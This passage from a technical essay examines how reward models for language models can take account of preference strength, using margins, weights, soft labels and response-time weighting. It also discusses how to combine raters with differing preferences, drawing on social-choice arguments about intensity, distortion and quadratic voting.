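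Afzali and colleagues provide a fairly direct test of this argument by comparing weight ranges with the same labeling method. Weights from 0 to 1 gave an average score of 72.7%, while weights from 0.5 to 1 gave 69.4%. Giving the least certain labels almost no weight worked better than giving them half weight. Their labels had many errors, so the benefit would probably be smaller with carefully checked human data.

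Raters failed to repeat some of their "much better" choices in the three-day retest, which suggests that even strong labels can be wrong. A weight makes such mistakes more harmful than a margin does. Suppose a reward model favors the right answer by 4 units, but a rater calls the other one "much better". The ordinary loss pushes the model toward the mistake with a strength of 0.98. A margin of 3 raises this to only 1.00, the most that any margin can produce, while a weight of 3 raises it to 2.95. A soft label of 0.95 makes the push slightly weaker than under the ordinary loss, at 0.93.

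A margin strengthens the push toward a mistaken label more when the reward model scores the two responses about equally. At a gap of zero, a margin of 3 raises that push from 0.50 to 0.95, and a weight of 3 raises it to 1.50. Both losses treat a confident mistake the same way as a strong preference that the reward model hasn't learned yet.

### Spacing the rewards

Margins should also make score gaps reflect how much better one answer is. There is little direct evidence of this, because most of these experiments measured which answer a model scored higher, not whether its score gaps had the right relative sizes.

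In the Llama 2 experiments, margins pushed the reward model's scores toward two extremes, and larger margins made this split more pronounced. Meta warned that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such changes in the scores. Its final reward models gave higher average scores to answers that people had rated higher on a seven-point scale, but Meta did not report the same test for models trained without margins.

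Weighting the loss doesn't give a reward model's scores a clear meaning either. Wang and colleagues' best reward model, which used weights and a further adjustment after training, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. Their helpfulness model's scores usually stayed between 0 and 4, the range of the ratings it was trained on, so a company could interpret a score without comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

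### Subtle comparisons

Giving more weight to strong preferences leaves less for slight ones. If the labels are split evenly among weights 1, 2 and 3, the slight preferences, with weight 1, get only a sixth of the total weight. This matters more as chatbots improve, because a growing share of comparisons are between two good answers.

The results so far don't show that weighting makes reward models worse at subtle comparisons. RewardBench has a category that mostly tests whether a model can tell a great answer from a good one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment without the helpfulness model, weights raised the score in this category from 80.3 to 83.5, while margins lowered it to 78.5. Llama 2's large margins reduced accuracy on negligible preferences by 0.2 points compared with no margin, a difference that could easily be chance.

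Deleting pairs with uncertain labels is riskier than giving them a small weight, because even these pairs seem to contain useful information. Afzali and colleagues also trained models on only the 30% of pairs with the most confident labels. These models scored 68.5% on average, compared with 72.3% for models trained on all the pairs with weights. On one dataset of helpful conversations, the scores were 58.7% and 70.8%.

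### Extreme preferences

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that strong preferences can make a reward model's other predictions unstable. Suppose raters prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time, but nobody has compared A with B. If one reward model learns 99.99% for the first preference and another learns 98.01%, both are within about one percentage point of the data. Yet the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters will prefer A to B 99.5% of the time according to one model and 50% according to the other. (The paper gives 96% instead of 99.5%, apparently because of an arithmetic error.)

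Near 100%, a tiny change in probability requires a large change in the score gap. A scores 9.2 above C in one model and 3.9 above C in the other. B scores about 3.9 above C, so A is far better than B in the first model and about the same as B in the second.

Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. The data contained two of the three possible comparisons, one of them with a 99% preference. Small changes in the other preference sometimes moved the model's preference in the missing comparison from near 0% to near 100%. Some large shifts occurred where the theory didn't predict them, and the researchers suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training may be the cause.

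They conclude that developers must either accept less stable predictions or weaken the strongest preferences. They suggest that the instability may be acceptable in a model that only suppresses unsafe behavior in a narrow area, but that weaker preferences may suit a general-purpose model better.

Margins could make the problem worse by pushing gaps toward extremes, but an accurate measure of preference strength could reduce it. If a company measured the gap of 3.9 between A and C directly, a 10% error would change the predicted preference for A over B from about 50% to 60%, a much smaller shift than in Xu and Kankanhalli's example. This would require a measure that still works when almost everyone makes the same choice. Response time does in theory, but it hasn't yet done so with AI answers.

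Soft labels avoid extreme gaps by limiting the target probability. A maximum target of 95%, for example, keeps a pair's gap near 2.9 if the model fits the target. But a company that used the same maximum for every strong preference would teach its reward model to penalize a lethal drug dose about as much as a wrong publication date.

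## Combining raters whose preferences differ in strength

A reward model gives each answer one score, but it learns from many raters who want different things. Companies usually pool all the raters' choices. If a minority cares much more than the majority, the pooled choices can favor an answer that is worse for the raters on average. Response times could in principle correct this, but only if it makes sense to compare the strength of one rater's preference with another's.

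### Three raters and two answers

Suppose three raters each compare answers A and B many times. In the drift-diffusion model (DDM), all three have a boundary of 1. Two moderately prefer A, with a drift of +1, and the third strongly prefers B, with a drift of −3.

| Rater | Drift | Probability of choosing A | Mean signed choice | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 0.88 | +0.76 | 0.76 |
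| Second | +1 | 0.88 | +0.76 | 0.76 |
| Third | −3 | 0.002 | −0.995 | 0.33 |
| Average | −0.33 | 0.59 | +0.18 | 0.62 |

If drift measures utility, B has the higher average utility, by 0.33. Yet the raters choose A in 59% of judgments, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices scores A higher. The strength of the third rater's preference has little effect on A's share, which would be 63% if that rater's drift were −1 instead of −3.

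Dividing the mean signed choice by the mean decision time recovers the strength of one rater's preference, but it fails for a mixed group. Here the pooled ratio is 0.176/0.618, or +0.28, which also favors A. The loss for choices and response times that Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2025 would give the same result. The pooled ratio weights each rater's drift by that rater's mean decision time, so the third rater, who cares most but decides quickly, counts less than half as much as either of the others.

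A company that knew who made each judgment could calculate the ratio for each rater and then average the results. But it would need many judgments from every rater, and preference datasets are often anonymous or contain only a few judgments per person.

### What pooled choices measure

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the answer to another one. This is equivalent to the Borda voting rule.

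With only two answers, the one that raters choose more often wins. With more answers, the Borda count can overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people who rank three colors. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Most of them prefer blue to red, but red has the highest Borda count because it wins 7 of the pairwise votes and blue wins 6.

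The Borda count does contain a crude sign of strength, since an option that someone ranks far above another also beats the options in between. But this sign depends on which other options raters happen to see. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate the problem with two equally common types of user and three answers:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
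|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If the third answer makes up 2% of the answers that raters see, training on pooled choices ranks the second answer first, as average utility does. If that share rises to 4%, the first answer moves to the top, although the raters' preferences haven't changed. More data wouldn't fix this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

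Pooling can also favor a compromise that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, there are three equally common types of user. One loves long summaries (utility 4), another loves short ones (also 4), and the third slightly prefers medium ones (1). Every type gives medium summaries a utility of 1, so they average 1, compared with 1.33 for short or long ones. Yet medium summaries win about 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so they have the highest Borda count.

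Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers by average utility if raters' disagreements behave like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer. It misranks them when some answers divide people much more strongly than others.

### An intense minority that choices can't reveal

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it might achieve only half of that.

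They let utilities range from 0 to 1. If each rater makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method that uses choices alone can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Here β is the Bradley–Terry score gap between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0. If raters pick the worse of those two answers 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

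The proof uses a small minority that strongly prefers one answer. Suppose 19% of raters give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 81% give A 0 and every other answer 0.1. With β at 4.6, each answer wins about half of its comparisons against any other, even though A's average utility is 0.19 and the others' is 0.08. A company couldn't identify A even with unlimited data, because the pooled choices would look the same if the minority strongly preferred a different answer.

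Ordinary RLHF can do worse than this limit. With the same β, its worst-case distortion is at most about 5.5 if training can change the language model freely. If training must keep the model close to its original version, as it usually does, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the model toward a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in the pooled votes, matches the limit of 2.34 in both settings. These are worst cases, so the loss on a typical dataset may be much smaller.

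Shirali and colleagues show that linking each judgment to just one other by the same rater allows a partial correction. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether some other small addition to the data could overcome the limit on distortion.

### A weight for each response time

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose adding response time to the choice data. Their method needs only one judgment from each anonymous rater. It turns each response time into a weight, multiplies the weight by +1 or −1 depending on the choice, and averages the results over all judgments.

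With a boundary of b, the weight for a decision that takes time t is

w(t) = Σ (c² / t − 1) · e^(−c² / 2t) / Σ (−1)^k · c · e^(−c² / 2t)

where both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and c = (2k + 1)b. For quick decisions, this is very close to b/t − 1/b. With a boundary of 1, the weights are:

| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

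Echenique and colleagues chose this function so that the signed weight averages exactly the rater's drift, whatever that drift is. This is possible because choice and time are independent in the simple DDM once the drift and boundary are fixed. A rater's signed choice averages tanh(br), where r is the drift, so the weight must average r/tanh(br). They prove that only one smooth function does this for every drift.

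The average signed weight is correct for each rater, so it is also correct for any mixture of raters. In the three-rater example, the raters' signed weights average +1, +1 and −3, so the overall average is −0.33 and the method correctly favors B.

This weighting makes the average noisy, because a few very quick decisions get most of the weight. In the example, a company would need about 270 judgments before the expected average was two standard errors below zero. It could collect that many for one pair, but a reward model has to learn from pairs that raters judge only once. Echenique and colleagues therefore assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They treat each judgment's signed weight as a rough measurement of the utility difference and use linear regression to estimate the raters' average feature weights. If the assumptions hold, the distortion approaches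 1 as the data grow.

### Estimating the boundary from the fastest responses

The weight depends on the boundary, which the company doesn't know. Echenique and colleagues estimate it by averaging e^(−λt) over all response times, where λ is a large number. Slow responses contribute almost nothing to this average. If L(λ) is the average, then −ln L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches the boundary as λ grows. A more accurate version compares two values of λ:

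estimated boundary = (ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ)) / √(2λ)

The suggested λ for 10,000 judgments is about 28. The three raters' true boundary is 1. Apart from chance error, the simple formula would give 0.77 and the improved one 0.97.

Relying on the fastest responses makes the estimate fragile. If 1% of the judgments are careless clicks after 0.02 units of time (about two seconds if the average response took a minute), the estimated boundary falls from 0.97 to 0.28. Reading time raises the estimate, to about 2.1 if every response includes 0.1 units of reading.

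Echenique and colleagues give a version that uses three values of λ to remove a fixed non-decision time. They leave the harder problem of reading time that varies between raters and texts for future work. For long AI answers, they suggest adding length as another feature in the regression.

### Tests on simulated and real choices

In one simulation, raters with different drifts compared the same two options. In another, the options had four features, which raters weighted differently. As the number of judgments grew, the choice-only Bradley–Terry model's error stopped falling, even though the model used the true boundary. The response-time method's error kept falling, and having to estimate the boundary increased that error only moderately. All the simulated raters followed the DDM and shared one boundary, so the simulations support the mathematics but don't test those assumptions.

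The researchers also reused the payment experiment from the 2025 paper, which has 13,793 choices by 98 people. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and treated the average of the 98 results as the truth. Then they removed the identities, pooled the choices and compared how closely estimates with and without response times matched the direction of that average. With 5,000 choices, the estimate with response times was about 4 degrees off (a cosine similarity of 0.998), and the estimate without them was about 6 degrees off (about 0.994).

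This is a small improvement on a task where pooled choices already worked well. The target is also imperfect, because each person's Bradley–Terry weights combine strength of preference with caution, so cautious people count for more in the average. The experiment shows that response times helped recover an average of individual models, but it doesn't show that this average matched the average utility.

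### Comparing strength between people

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Two of them are that no single person dictates the result and that the collective ranking of two options doesn't depend on a third. The Borda count violates the second of these conditions, as the example with 2% and 4% shows.

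Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only each person's ranking of the options. Echenique and colleagues cite 1977 work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who showed that adding up utilities becomes possible once people's utilities are comparable. To compare average utilities, a company has to know whether one rater's gain is larger than another's loss, but not which of them is better off overall.

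Echenique and colleagues get this comparability by assuming that all raters share a boundary. This is a strong assumption, because an impatient rater with a weak preference can decide as quickly as a careful one with a strong preference. Suppose the third rater's drift is only −1 but their boundary is 0.5. The average drift is then +0.33, so A is better. With the weights for a boundary of 1, the method would estimate the third rater's drift as −3.1 and favor B.

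Estimating the boundary doesn't solve this. Echenique and colleagues prove that if raters' boundaries differ, the estimate approaches the boundary of the least cautious raters, which is 0.5 here. The method would measure the third rater's drift correctly but score the other two at about +0.12 each. The average would be −0.25, which still favors B. Echenique and colleagues recommend estimating a separate boundary for each group that is likely to differ in caution, such as people who use different screens. This works if the company can identify the groups and caution varies little within them.

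Even if all raters had the same boundaries, their utilities wouldn't be comparable, because drift measures a utility difference relative to the noise in a rater's evidence. The third rater might care three times as much as the others, or might care equally but judge with a third of the noise and stop after a third as much evidence. Both cases produce the same choices and response times, but in the second, A has the higher average utility. An expert who clearly sees the difference between two medical answers could therefore look like someone who cares a lot about it. No amount of data on choices and response times can distinguish the two, so the company has to assume that noise is about the same for everyone.

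There is some evidence that response speed reflects differences in strength between people. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) surveyed about 8,000 people online about happiness, trust, politics and other subjects. People first gave a broad answer, such as "rather happy", and then chose between a stronger and a weaker version of it, such as "very happy" and "moderately happy". In all 28 comparisons, those who chose the stronger version had answered the first question faster on average, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1% level.

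To correct for personal speed, Liu and Netzer divided each response time by the time the same person took to report their marital status, a question with an obvious answer. A company could do something similar by asking raters which of two short answers is in French. If one rater takes 4 seconds on that question and another takes 8, and both then take 40 seconds on a real comparison, their adjusted times are 10 and 5. Liu and Netzer acknowledge that the correction fails if people differ in how carefully they treat hard questions but not easy ones. They also relied on people's own descriptions of preference strength, which may mean different things to different people.

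A more cautious approach is to assume only that stronger preferences produce faster choices. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) shows which conclusions follow from such assumptions. If a researcher knew exactly how speed depends on strength, the choices and times would reveal the whole distribution of strengths. With less knowledge, the researcher can draw only some conclusions. For example, the deadline test from *Time will tell* can show that one option has the higher average utility if, by every deadline, people have chosen it at least as often as the other.

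In the three-rater example, about 22% of judgments come within the first 0.25 units of time, and two-thirds of those favor B, but A leads over all judgments. The test is therefore inconclusive. That is better than the wrong conclusion from pooled choices, but the company still doesn't know which answer to prefer.

### Whether stronger preferences should count for more

Even with a perfect measure of preference strength, we would still have to decide how much influence strength should have. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked what should happen when a minority prefers its option much more strongly than the majority prefers another. Willmoore Kendall and George Carey returned to this "intensity problem" in 1968. In most elections, a vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels, although people who care more can campaign, donate or make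 the effort to vote.

The utilitarian argument is that a small benefit to many people can matter less than a large loss to a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students about college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Suppose reading about the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. Mentioning the grant would then raise average utility by 1.2 units, but training on pooled choices would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

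The economist John Harsanyi gave a more formal argument in 1955. He assumed that every person's preferences among gambles, and society's, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions of coherence, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so treating everyone equally still requires a way to compare the units of their utilities.

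Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for reward models. Adding 10 to all of one rater's utilities doesn't change that rater's choices, but it could change which rater is worst off. A company therefore can't use choices to maximize the utility of the worst-off rater. Under some technical conditions, only a weighted sum of the raters' utilities avoids this problem, and Shirali and colleagues consider equal weights the natural option.

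Defenders of equal votes object that people should have the same influence however strongly they feel. One reply is that majority rule isn't neutral either, because it gives a mild dislike of reading about grants the same weight as a student's need for money. But the objection is stronger for questions such as how a chatbot should describe an election, where a user who cares passionately about politics has no obvious right to more influence. For such questions, a company could give each rater the same total influence and use strength only to divide it among that rater's comparisons. If the three raters judged only the one pair, A would then win by majority vote.

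Fanatics are a harder case. If 99 raters prefer a respectful answer by 1 unit and one rater prefers an insulting answer by 100, average utility favors the insult. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A company can cap the strength of any one judgment. With a cap of 3, the fanatic would count as much as three of the mild raters. The company can also exclude some preferences altogether, as Harsanyi proposed for those based on malice or envy. Either way, it has to decide which preferences deserve weight, because response times can't determine that.

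Weak preferences can be misleading too. Someone who has always received poor medical advice may hardly mind a poor answer, because they have learned to expect nothing better. The philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive. Weighting votes by strength would give this person less influence than a demanding user who might gain less from a good answer. Giving everyone an equal vote would help if the person still slightly prefers the better answer, but not if they have come to prefer the worse one. In that case, the company also needs evidence of how answers affect people, such as whether a patient recovers.

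Measuring strength by speed favors fast readers. Suppose two raters both have a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1, but the company leaves 0.1 units of reading time in the fast reader's response times and 0.5 units in the slow reader's. Their estimated drifts would be about 0.61 and 0.13, so the fast reader would have almost five times as much influence. If the slow readers are mostly older people or people reading in a second language, the reward model would give too little weight to their preferences. An easy baseline question can reduce this bias, and a company could check for it by comparing average weights across groups of raters.

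### Raters who know that speed counts

Raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences even when only choices count, because the Borda count can reward ranking a rival option below its true place. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this weakness. Weighting choices by response time gives raters a much simpler way to gain influence, which is to click quickly. With a boundary of 1, a choice made after 0.1 units of time counts 58 times as much as one made after 1 unit.

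If the two raters who prefer A always clicked on it after 0.25 units, each would get a weight of +3. The average would change from −0.33 to +1, and A would win. Raters who need to read before they know which answer they prefer may pick the wrong one if they click early. But someone who only wants to promote answers that mention a particular politician can click early without that risk, because they can find the name in a second.

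A company can cap the weights to limit how much any one rater can exaggerate. With a cap of 3, honest raters with drifts of 1 and 3 would get average weights of about 0.83 and 2.16. The overall average in the example would be −0.17, which still favors B but understates the difference. The cap doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. If all three raters clicked fast enough to reach the cap, their weights would be +3, +3 and −3, and the result would be the same as a majority vote.

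Keeping the method secret might preserve honest behavior for a while, but secrecy conflicts with informed consent, and raters may notice that the website records their times.

In quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, people buy votes with money or credits, and the total price is the square of the number of votes. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so people should stop when another vote is no longer worth its price. If they all think a vote is equally likely to affect the outcome, they buy votes in proportion to how much they care. In the three-rater example, the first two raters might buy one vote each and the third might buy three, so B would win by 3 votes to 2.

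If raters paid for votes with money, rich people would have more influence, so a company would probably give every rater the same number of credits to spend across many comparisons. A rater with 100 credits could cast one vote on each of 100 pairs or ten votes on a single pair. Exaggerating one preference leaves fewer credits for the others. With equal budgets, the company also doesn't have to compare utilities between people, because it gives everyone the same means of influence without claiming that everyone cares equally.

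Credits also create problems. A user who split 100 credits evenly between two accounts could buy about 14 votes on one pair instead of 10, so the company would have to prevent duplicate accounts. Paid raters usually have no stake in how the chatbot behaves and little reason to spend credits carefully. Deciding how many votes to cast also adds effort to every comparison.
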